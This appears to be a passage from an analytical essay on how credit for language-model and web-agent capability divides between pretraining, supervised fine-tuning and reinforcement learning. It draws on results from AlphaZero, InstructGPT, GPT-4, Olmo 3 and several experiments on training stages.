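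These reports come from companies describing their own products, and none of them isolates what RL added to a pretrained model. Deep research started from an early version of o3, which had already been through a great deal of RL, and Fulford said that much of deep research's analytical ability came from o3's training. OpenAI (2025) later moved Operator from GPT-4o to o3 as well. Moonshot said little about the internal model it used as the starting point for Kimi-Researcher. Tobin also conceded that researchers in 2015 and 2016 were trying to use RL before they had strong pretrained models, and he thinks RL works now because pretraining and supervised fine-tuning work.

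Access to tools is another confounder. Deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 9.1% for OpenAI's earlier o1, but it could browse and run code while o1 could not. In the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI releases deep research agent*, one commenter suggested that tools might explain most of the gap. Another replied that teaching the model to use tools was much of the purpose of the training. Both could be right, and testing o3 with the same tools but without the browsing training would show whether they are.

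The best evidence agent developers offer for reward-based training is their experience of what worked. Several teams that could have used scripts or demonstrations chose end-to-end RL, and others have since had success with it. *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL* (Gao et al., 2026) reported that its search agent outperformed deep research and Kimi-Researcher, though only with an extra summarising tool and 16 parallel attempts per question.

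### Small gains compound over long tasks

Byrnes's 20-step problem is also one of the best arguments for RL. If a task needs $n$ steps and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time therefore solves the 20-step problem once in $10^{20}$ tries, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time solves it in 36% of tries. Raising $p$ by 1% of its value multiplies the success rate on a 20-step task by $1.01^{20}$, or about 1.22.

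The table shows how this affects training. The last column gives the share of groups of eight attempts that contain at least one success. A group with no successes provides no learning signal for GRPO.

| Success rate per step | Success rate on a 20-step task | Groups of eight with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in $10^{20}$ | practically none |
| 50% | 1 in a million | 0.0008% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 0.6% |
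| 80% | 1.2% | 9% |
| 90% | 12% | 65% |
| 95% | 36% | 97% |

If an agent succeeded at each step 10% of the time, training on the full task would never start. But the agent would complete a two-step version 1% of the time, and about 8% of groups of attempts would contain a success. Practice on short tasks can then raise the success rate per step until the agent can learn longer ones.

Kimi-Researcher's exam score rose from 8.6% to 26.9%. If every question required 23 independent and equally difficult steps, which is unrealistic, those scores would correspond to success rates of 89.9% and 94.5% per step. An improvement of less than five percentage points at each step would then be enough to triple the score.

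Byrnes could accept all of this and still reply that the model could already take every step. RL supplies about 65 bits of selection in the 20-step example, far more than the 10 in his original one, but he can answer that a random policy is also less likely to solve a longer task. If a random policy had a $10^{-100}$ chance of getting each step right, imitation would supply about 6,600 bits, a hundred times as many as RL.

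Byrnes's reply explains well where the knowledge behind each step came from, as long as the starting model takes every step fairly often. It would fail if the solution depended on a step the model almost never took, but RL would also have trouble finding such a step.

### Learning from mistakes

The calculation above treats every mistake as fatal, but a web agent can often go back. Suppose an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and notices and repairs half of its mistakes. Its effective success rate per step is

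$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$$

so it completes the 20-step task 36% of the time instead of 12%, although it makes as many mistakes as before. If it repaired 80% of them, it would succeed 67% of the time.

Demonstrations are a poor way for an agent to learn to recover from its own mistakes. A person who makes a mistake on 1% of steps will make none in 82% of 20-step recordings, while an agent that makes a mistake on 10% of steps will make at least one in 88% of 20-step attempts. Recordings from another model might contain more recoveries, but they would be recoveries from that model's mistakes, not the agent's.

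In RL, the agent trains on its own attempts, including its mistakes. If it makes the same mistake in two attempts at a task and recovers in only one, the successful attempt gets a positive advantage and the other a negative one, so training makes the recovery more likely. This fits OpenAI's statements that RL taught Operator to correct errors and deep research to backtrack. It would also explain why more error-free demonstrations might not help much.

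Byrnes tentatively thinks that models learn these moves (pressing on, backtracking, questioning an assumption or trying another strategy) by imitation, and that RL then teaches them when to use each. He bases this partly on an interpretability study of open models that he considers old by the standards of the field. But knowing when to backtrack is a large part of being good at browsing, and Byrnes doubts that a model can learn such judgement well by imitation.

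A more damaging reply is that imitation can also use the model's own mistakes. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay described a method in which a person gives a struggling model corrections and hints until it solves a problem. Developers then remove the hints and train the model on the transcript. He thought AI companies had been doing something like this on a large scale. If it works, the capability comes from practice on the model's own attempts, and a reward is just an easy way to choose which attempts to learn from.

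### Going beyond the demonstrator

Imitation also seems limited in that copying experts does not directly train a model to surpass them. The clearest evidence that RL can pass this limit comes from board games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go only by playing against itself. The researchers also trained a second network with the same architecture to predict the moves of human experts. This network was better at predicting professional moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

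After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program with the same algorithm and architecture that also used human games and hand-designed features.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. Starting from random weights, the program overtook Stockfish, a leading chess engine, after four hours of training. It also independently discovered the 12 openings that people play most often. RL thus gave the program some of the knowledge it could have gained by imitating people, as well as knowledge beyond that.

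AlphaZero also weakens the argument from bits, because it shows that a reward carrying little information can produce a large gain in ability. It played 44 million training games of chess, each of which ended in a win, a draw or a loss. One such result carries at most 1.58 bits, so all the results together carried at most 70 million bits, or about 9 megabytes. Good chess play follows from the rules, and a program with enough computing power can work much of it out without further information.

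The way AlphaZero does this, however, is very different from RL on language models. Before each training move, it runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. It then adjusts its network to reduce

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game and $v$ is the network's prediction of it. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ holds the network's move probabilities, and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ holds those produced by the search. The last term keeps the weights small. The middle term has the same form as the loss in behaviour cloning, with the search as the demonstrator. AlphaZero is largely imitating a stronger player, which is its own network combined with search.

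Search made the larger AlphaGo Zero much stronger, raising its Elo rating from 3,055 to 5,185. A 200-point lead on that scale means winning about 75% of games. The search depends on perfect knowledge of the rules, which AlphaZero uses to work out the position after any sequence of moves and to score finished games. A web agent has no such simulator. It can't test 800 ways through a checkout in advance to see how the shop would respond, although developers can let it practise on copies of websites that they reset after each attempt. AlphaZero's learning was also narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on RL and games, notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

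Developers of language models nonetheless hope for something similar. Moonshot's technical report on its next model, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a shift from static imitation to learning through interaction, and mentions the belief that agents can acquire superhuman capabilities through their own exploration. This looks most plausible in mathematics, because a proof checker can evaluate any number of attempts without error, much as the rules of chess determine the result of any game.

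By July 2026, language models had produced new mathematical results on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and on the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. No human had found these results, so nobody could have demonstrated them to the models. Models built on human text can therefore do more than repeat what people have already worked out.

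AI results on open mathematical conjectures don't show that RL was responsible, because developers haven't disclosed enough about their training to separate its effects from those of pretraining. Pretraining gives a model access to the work of far more mathematicians than any one person could read, and combining their methods might let it surpass each of them even without RL. Byrnes argued that mathematicians with the right background could quickly understand such results using concepts they already had, which suggested to him that RL had not built a new body of knowledge the way it had with AlphaZero. He was thinking mainly of the unit distance conjecture. He believed that the model's reasoning on the Jacobian conjecture was not public and that mathematicians were still somewhat puzzled about how it had reached the answer.

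### What this view predicts

If reward-based training creates capability, a chat model trained on human preferences should clearly outperform one trained on good demonstrations from the same starting point. Sampling many responses from the demonstration-trained model and keeping the best should not close the gap. A small set of examples might be enough to make a base model sound like an assistant, but not to make it able to complete long tasks. For web agents with the same starting model and harness, RL should help most on tasks with many steps and many chances to recover from mistakes, and extra demonstrations should not produce the same gain.

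The view also predicts that an RL-trained model will solve some tasks that its starting model fails no matter how many times it tries, as Nvidia researchers reported in 2025 for a long training run called ProRL. But such results are hard to interpret because success rates multiply across steps. If a starting model gets each step right 10% of the time, it solves a three-step task about once in 1,000 attempts, so a researcher who runs enough attempts will probably see it succeed. A 20-step task will look impossible for the same model, even though its steps are no harder. Byrnes would also expect the model to succeed occasionally on the short task and appear unable to do the long one.

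A more telling experiment would be to take a successful run by the RL-trained model, stop before each step and ask the starting model for the next one. If the starting model finds every step within a few tries, RL has mostly made existing abilities reliable. If the run depends on a step that the starting model almost never proposes, the case that RL created something new is much stronger.

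## Whether the credit can be divided between training stages

People who credit pretraining and people who credit RL both treat an agent's capability as a sum, with one part from each stage. A third view is that the stages are complements, so what one adds depends on how much of the other the model has had. On this view, the claim that one stage supplies "most of the capability" has no single meaning. One commenter on Byrnes's essay came close to this view, writing that how imitation and RLVR interact probably matters more than which gets the credit.

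### The order of adding up

Take a web agent that completes 45% of its tasks. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither stage | 0% |
| RL alone | 0% |
| Pretraining alone | 5% |
| Both | 45% |

How the 45 points are divided depends on which stage is added first. If pretraining comes first, it adds 5 points and RL adds the other 40. If RL comes first, it adds nothing, because a network with random weights never completes a task and so never receives a reward. Pretraining then adds all 45. Nobody trains agents in that order, but considering it shows how much would remain without pretraining.

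Both slogans fit these numbers. RL can be said to create the capability, since it raises the agent's success rate from 5% to 45%, but pretraining can also be said to supply it, since RL achieves nothing without pretraining. The agent would lose 89% of its successes without RL and 100% without pretraining. These percentages add up to 189%, so they can't be each stage's share of the credit.

The usual compromise is to average each stage's contribution over all possible orders. In the example, pretraining gets (5 + 45)/2 = 25 points and RL gets (40 + 0)/2 = 20. This average is the Shapley value, which *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes as the unique fair division rule in cooperative games. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) applies it to forecasts of loan losses, where adding up the causes one at a time also gives answers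 that depend on the order.

That seems to favor pretraining slightly, but 40 of the 45 points appear only when the model has had both stages, and the Shapley value splits those 40 equally between them. The result also depends on how many stages one counts, even though the agent is the same. Suppose mid-training counts as a separate stage from the earlier pretraining, and the agent can do nothing without both. RL then adds 40 points only when it comes last, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so its average contribution falls from 20 points to 13.3.

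The order matters in real experiments too. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model, saving checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint they ran RL directly and, separately, SFT followed by RL. In their example of the SFT-first route, SFT raised the share of grade-school mathematics problems the model could solve within 32 attempts, and RL then lowered it slightly, so RL seemed only to make the model more reliable. But when they ran RL directly on the same checkpoint, RL also raised that share.

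After about 10 billion tokens of pretraining, applying RL directly and applying it after SFT led to similar scores. The two approaches differed mostly in how much of the improvement could be credited to each stage. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model had less left to learn from RL after SFT because SFT had already shown it solutions to the same questions.

### How pretraining changes what RL is worth

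The best evidence that the stages are complements comes from experiments that vary both. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained chess models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning and then ran RL on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they fitted the formula

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

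where $R$ is the success rate on a single attempt, $L$ the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens and $C$ the compute spent on RL. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount.

Because $g$ grows with $T$, RL's contribution can't be separated into a term of its own, as it could if $g$ were constant. Ten times as much RL compute adds more to a model that has trained on more games. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. The fit holds only locally and breaks down on puzzles that are already easy for the model.

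Not every improvement in pretraining makes RL more effective. Bansal and colleagues found that a model with 4 billion parameters started with a higher score than their smaller model but gained no more from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining, however, made RL more effective. Shen and colleagues also found that the amount of data affected $g$ more than the size of the model did.

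RL can fail to add any capability when a model has had too little relevant pretraining. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated arithmetic word problems in different story settings so that they could control exactly what was in the training data. When one setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the model did not learn to solve problems in that setting through RL, even though half of the RL problems used it. At 1%, it did learn to solve them, including problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting had only two.

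Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides of the debate "do not truly conflict". RL only made the model more reliable on problems like those in pretraining, but training it with RL on problems slightly harder than it had seen before enabled it to solve ones it previously couldn't.

### Four meanings of "most"

A claim that one training stage supplies most of the capability could be about how often the model succeeds in a single attempt, which tasks it can solve at all, how much information or selection the stage contributes, or what it would take to replace the stage.

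In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the credit due to RL and to pretraining depends on whether success is measured on the first attempt or within 16 attempts. RL consistently raised success on the first attempt. For the larger models, however, it left success within 16 attempts nearly unchanged or slightly worse, and extra pretraining often improved it more. First-attempt success matters most for an agent that places orders, but success over many attempts matters more when a program can check the answers and discard the failures.

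Counting the bits of selection each stage contributes nearly always favours pretraining. In the invented example, RL multiplies the success rate by nine, which is only 3.2 bits, while pretraining contributes many more because it starts from a network with almost no chance of success. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) offers a more useful version of the idea, arguing that methods such as best-of-n succeed if and only if the pretrained model puts enough probability on good responses. This makes pretraining a precondition for success, but it doesn't determine what share of the credit pretraining should get.

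The crux for Christiano and Habryka in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was whether supervised training on good dialogues could have replaced RLHF. Researchers have since tried to estimate how much pretraining it would take to replace later forms of RL. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Epoch AI fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores, then estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a test of PhD-level science questions, the estimate was about nine times as much. For other pairs of models and tests, the central estimate was around ten times, with a wide range. Reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the compute.

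That makes RL hard to replace with more pretraining, at least on tests of this kind, though pretraining would be far harder to replace with RL. Epoch AI warns that the estimates are very uncertain and that part of the gain comes from letting the model think for longer. About a tenth of the benchmarks it checked showed essentially no improvement.

### Where supervised fine-tuning belongs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is hard to place in a comparison between pretraining and RL. It uses the same loss as pretraining but is a form of fine-tuning, so it is grouped with RL when pretraining is compared with fine-tuning, and with pretraining when imitation is compared with RL.

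The SFT examples often come from models rather than people, which makes the credit harder to divide. According to the survey *Deep Research* (2025), developers of research agents mainly get their SFT data from stronger models or from successive versions of the agent. *CUA-Master* (2026), which describes a computer-use agent, uses SFT on verified runs and then RL with rewards from automatic verifiers, so checking for success shapes both stages. The web-agent paper *Agent Q* (2024) uses the name "reinforced fine-tuning" for ordinary SFT on runs that a reward model or verifier has filtered.

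The mathematics shows how thin the line is. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) writes SFT as maximising

$$J_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = \sum_{\tau} \mu(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\log \pi(\tau)$$

over attempts $\tau$ with positive reward $R$, where $\mu$ is the distribution the examples come from. Ordinary SFT is the case in which every reward is 1 and $\mu$ has nothing to do with the model. If the examples are the model's own attempts, $\mu$ equals $\pi$ at the start of training, and with rewards of 0 and 1 the gradient is

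$$\sum_{\tau} \pi(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla\log \pi(\tau) = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)]$$

The first step of supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successes follows the gradient of the expected reward, so it is also a step of reinforcement learning. The two methods diverge after that unless developers keep collecting new attempts from the updated model.

Byrnes classifies training by where the ability came from, so he counts SFT on the reasoning of another company's RL-trained model as RL. He adds that the right way to handle such cases depends on what you are trying to find out. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) instead classifies training by its objective, so training a model to reproduce recorded actions counts as supervised learning even if that model collected the actions itself.

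Assigning credit by training objective is easy, but it gives SFT all the credit when a student model copies what its teacher learned through RL. Assigning credit by the source of the ability avoids this but requires the model's whole history, which outsiders rarely have. For instance, Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3, nominally a non-reasoning model, was partly distilled from a version of the reasoning model R1. Text from RL-trained models also ends up on the web, so Byrnes's rule, applied strictly, would count some pretraining as RL. His rule is better for tracing where an ability first came from, while the objective is more useful to a developer deciding what training to run next.

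The choice also affects Christiano's comparison of text-davinci-002 with the RLHF-tuned text-davinci-003. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, citing OpenAI's index of its models, wrote that the training examples for text-davinci-002 seemed to be the model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. If so, human ratings shaped both models, and the modest gap Christiano saw between them is weak evidence about how capable a model can become by imitating people.

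### Questions that remain

The third view can easily become an excuse for not answering the question. Biologists face a similar problem, because genes and environment jointly produce every trait. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) accepts that neither deserves particular credit for an individual's trait, but argues that one may still explain more of the variation across a population. Likewise, nobody can divide GPT-5.2's ability between its training stages, but if its pretraining loss is about the same as GPT-4's, post-training probably explains most of the difference in ability between the two models.

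Developers can also decide where to spend additional money without dividing the credit between training stages. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, for example, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget for their 20-million-parameter model grew.

Several disagreements survive once the terms are fixed, and experiments can address each of them.

- Does RL make new tasks solvable? Researchers can test this by sampling many attempts from a model before and after RL. *KARL* (2026) reports that RL enabled a search agent to solve prompts it had previously failed in 16 attempts, but a model with a 5% chance of success would fail 16 times in a row 44% of the time. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the starting model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the RL-trained model solved 19.

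- When RL fails to teach something, is it out of reach or was the run too short? The test is to repeat the run with a larger budget. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models on puzzles where a key usually opens a chest but the player should sometimes switch to a hammer. They found that a run had even odds of learning to switch if about 35 groups of attempts could be expected to contain a successful switch. At one level of rarity, no run learned it on the normal budget, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times as much.

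- Does RL find new steps or only combine old ones? This requires pretraining data whose contents researchers know completely. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) generates its data from a known grammar, which makes it possible to check every step the model later produces. Shen and colleagues found that RL promoted some correct chess moves that had been rare before, but they counted any move with a probability below 5% as rare, and a move just under that threshold would turn up about once in 20 samples.

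- Could imitation do the same job at a reasonable price? Here the comparison is between RL and SFT from the same checkpoint, with different numbers of demonstrations. With one solution per problem, Bansal and colleagues found that RL beat SFT on first attempts. With about 23 solutions per problem, SFT alone beat RL when the model had 8 or 32 attempts. *Agent Q* reports that SFT on filtered runs mostly did worse than RL and other alternatives.

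- Do the gains reach beyond the training tasks? Researchers can test this by holding some tasks out of RL. In one of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' runs, the model learned to switch tools even for a rule on which it had never tried the switch during RL. That is transfer within one kind of puzzle, and it says little about whether practice on shopping sites would help an agent do research.

- Do results from small models hold for large ones? Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' models had at most 85 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues' had 100 million, and the largest that Shen and colleagues trained had 1 billion. Repeating such experiments at the frontier would mean running RL from many checkpoints of a very large model, which few organisations besides the leading AI companies could afford.

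## What human feedback added to conversational models

A program can check answers in mathematics, but conversational models are usually judged by which responses people prefer. The InstructGPT paper is an early and unusually detailed comparison of training stages on that measure. Ouyang and colleagues took GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, trained them on demonstrations and then with RLHF, and asked raters to compare the outputs. Most prompts came from customers experimenting with OpenAI's models. Only about 8% were chat, while 46% asked the model to write something, such as a story or an advertisement.

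### InstructGPT

About 40 contractors supplied the human data.

| Stage | Training prompts | Share from customers | What the contractors supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11% | a written response |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 80% | a ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| RL | 31,144 | 100% | nothing |

Ranking four responses gives 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the contractors' rankings produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus any ties. The RL stage needed no further human work because the reward model scored the language model's 256,000 attempts, about eight per prompt.

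The researchers tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. GPT-3 did better when the prompt began with a few examples, chosen through a small competition, but raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They also preferred it 73% of the time to a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations. Raters who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. On tasks such as summarisation, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

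Christiano and Habryka disagreed about whether good demonstrations could have replaced RLHF, and the 73% figure is the closest thing to an answer from this period. It suggests that RLHF had a clear advantage, but it may overstate what RL itself contributed, because the two models learned from different data. Contractors wrote 89% of the SFT prompts, and half of their demonstrations were no longer than 18 tokens. The reward model learned mostly from customers' prompts, and the RL stage used only those, so the RLHF model had much more training on the kind of prompt in the test.

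RL also didn't start from the SFT model that it beat. It started from a separate checkpoint that had made two passes over the demonstrations instead of 16, with some pretraining text mixed in. More and longer demonstrations on customers' prompts might have narrowed the gap. (LIMA, a 2023 experiment, tested how far a small set of carefully chosen demonstrations could go.)

The best-known result is that raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. On these customers' prompts, RLHF made up for the hundredfold difference in size, and the small model was more useful because it did what people asked. It was still less capable and scored far lower on standard tests. With examples in the prompt, it scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday events, against 79% for the large GPT-3. In translation from French, it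 scored 28 against 40 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

This usefulness took little compute to add. Training the large GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second. SFT took 4.9, or 0.13% of that, and the RLHF model took 60, or 1.6%. Even the 60 includes a good deal of ordinary next-token training, which the researchers added to the RL stage to repair some damage.

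### The losses on standard tests

RLHF on its own made the model worse than GPT-3 at several tasks. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, all measured with examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading and arithmetic (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
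| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative (%) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

The remedy was to keep pretraining during RL. Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the usual objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}[\log \pi(x)]$$

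The new term rewards the model for predicting text from GPT-3's pretraining data. The researchers set its weight, $\gamma$, to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every RL attempt. Adding the term recovered most of the lost performance and barely changed raters' preferences, though scores on DROP and translation stayed below GPT-3's.

A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. In tests on the smallest model, raising $\beta$ to 100 times its normal value did not fully restore the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on customers' prompts, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts seldom require.

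Later work suggests that RL does not always cause such losses. When Bansal and colleagues trained their 1-billion-parameter model on mathematics, SFT lowered its scores on six unrelated benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average, while RL left them essentially unchanged. They rewarded correct answers rather than responses favored by a model of human preferences, which may explain why RL did much less harm than it did to InstructGPT.

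TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, is the exception in the table. SFT hardly changed the score, but RLHF nearly tripled it. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the prompt. When the researchers replaced the examples in the prompt with an instruction to answer "I have no comment" if unsure, the RLHF model without pretraining text gave a true and informative answer only 38% of the time, because it declined more often.

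InstructGPT also followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although its fine-tuning data was about 96% English and contained very little code. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 could do these tasks too, but needed more careful prompting. GPT-3 answered one question about a short program correctly about half the time. This looks like elicitation, since fine-tuning improved the model's answers about code with almost no human feedback on code.

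### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared a much stronger model before and after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice sections of 28 exams, including the SAT, the LSAT and three sommelier tests. After RLHF it averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams appears to come mainly from pretraining.

Scores on individual exams changed more than the averages did. RLHF raised the score on 13 exams and lowered it on 15, with changes ranging from a gain of 13 points in AP Chemistry to a loss of 13 in AP Microeconomics. Most of this variation is probably noise, since the microeconomics section had 30 questions and the loss amounts to four of them. The average also gives every exam the same weight. On by far the longest, a medical self-assessment with 1,080 questions, the score fell from 77.9% to 74.7%. Nothing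 in these results suggests that RLHF made GPT-4 more knowledgeable, and it may have made the model slightly less so.

However, the format favours this conclusion. Each prompt began with sample questions, worked explanations and answers, so the base model only had to continue the pattern. This is a fair test of knowledge, but it removes the main problem that fine-tuning is supposed to solve. OpenAI did not make the same comparison for essays and other free responses, because its method of collecting them probably favours a model that can follow instructions.

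Conversation requires many abilities that a multiple-choice exam doesn't test. A user may ask a vague question, add a condition three messages later or ask for something the model should refuse, and there is often no single correct answer. In OpenAI's results, exam performance and conversational performance are only loosely related. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam and GPT-3.5 around the 10th, but raters preferred GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's on only 70% of 5,214 user prompts. Raters preferred InstructGPT to its SFT counterpart at a similar rate, 73%, and that gain required no new pretrained model, although the prompts and the competing models were different.

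RLHF also changed GPT-4 in ways that the exam average doesn't show. On TruthfulQA, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of GPT-4's improvement came after RLHF, as it had with InstructGPT. RLHF also made GPT-4's calibration worse. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, for example, about 80% of them are right. The base model came close to this on a set of multiple-choice questions, but the fine-tuned model was much further off.

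### The evidence from product releases

Christiano and Habryka argued before the GPT-4 report came out, and they relied largely on products whose training OpenAI had only partly described. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 seems to isolate the effect of RL best, because both models apparently came from the same GPT-3.5 base and only 003 was trained with RL. But human ratings may have influenced 002's training too, and OpenAI warned that it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time, so 003 may have had newer data.

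One developer who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year reported that the big improvement came with 002, and that the step to 003 was much less clear. This fits Christiano's view that RLHF added only a modest amount. But it doesn't show that supervised training caused the earlier jump, because the older model the developer compared with 002 was built on GPT-3, so the improvement combines better pretraining with fine-tuning.

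ChatGPT's reception is harder still to interpret. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. It was free and had a simple chat window, while its predecessors were mainly available through an interface for developers. Text-davinci-003 had come out days earlier, so there was no time to see whether a similar model would have attracted the public without the chat window. Early users also disagreed about ChatGPT's quality. One had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in informal Turing tests and thought ChatGPT was in a different class, while another thought it was about as good as text-davinci-003 and more annoying. The user numbers show demand for the product, but not how much of that demand was due to RLHF rather than the price and the interface.

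The Bing chatbot Sydney is weak evidence for Habryka's view, even if the guess that Microsoft trained it without RLHF was right. Sydney was part of a search engine, and Microsoft may have chosen its training data and instructions less carefully than OpenAI did for ChatGPT. One failed product made without RLHF doesn't show that every such product would fail. To test that, Microsoft would have had to train the same base model with and without RLHF and put both versions in the same product.

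### An open model, stage by stage

Several developers now release a checkpoint after each stage of fine-tuning, so researchers no longer have to guess what each stage changed in those models. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows changes from one stage to the next in three such families, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5. The Allen Institute for AI's report on Olmo 3 also gives test scores after each stage.

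Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a chat model that answers directly and a reasoning model that writes out long reasoning first, both built on the same base model. Each went through SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then RL. DPO learns from pairs of responses without a reward model. It uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which can be turned around to give the reward:

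$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference between two rewards. In its standard form, DPO therefore minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

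where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. For Olmo 3, many of these choices did not come from people. The researchers paired a response from a strong model with one from a weaker model and treated the first as the better.

The table shows results for the 32-billion-parameter models. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge open-ended answers against those of a reference model, with a correction for length. IFBench tests whether the model follows precise instructions, ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

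| Test | Chat: SFT | Chat: DPO | Chat: RL | Reasoning: SFT | Reasoning: DPO | Reasoning: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |
| IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 68.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic | 30.6 | 51.1 | 61.7 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 80.1 |
| MMLU | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 86.4 |

For the chat model, DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 27.5 points and RL then lowered it by 9.9. The reasoning model finished with the same score it had after SFT. RL also lowered the smaller chat model's score, but not the smaller reasoning model's. Preference comparisons therefore helped conversation a great deal, while RL aimed largely at checkable tasks reversed some of the gain.

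RLHF combines learning from comparisons with training on the model's own attempts, whereas DPO only learns from comparisons. Ettinger and colleagues report that DPO continued to improve the reasoning model after imitation had stopped helping. This supports Habryka's doubt that demonstrations would have been enough, but it also suggests that some of RLHF's advantage came from the comparisons and would have been available without RL.

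RL was much more important on AIME, the mathematics competition, where it added 34.6 points to the chat model's score, more than twice as much as DPO. The reasoning model gained only 7.4 points from RL because it already scored 66.2% after SFT, compared with 8.2% for the chat model. Its SFT examples contained long reasoning that other models had written, so part of that 66.2% may come from RL on those models.

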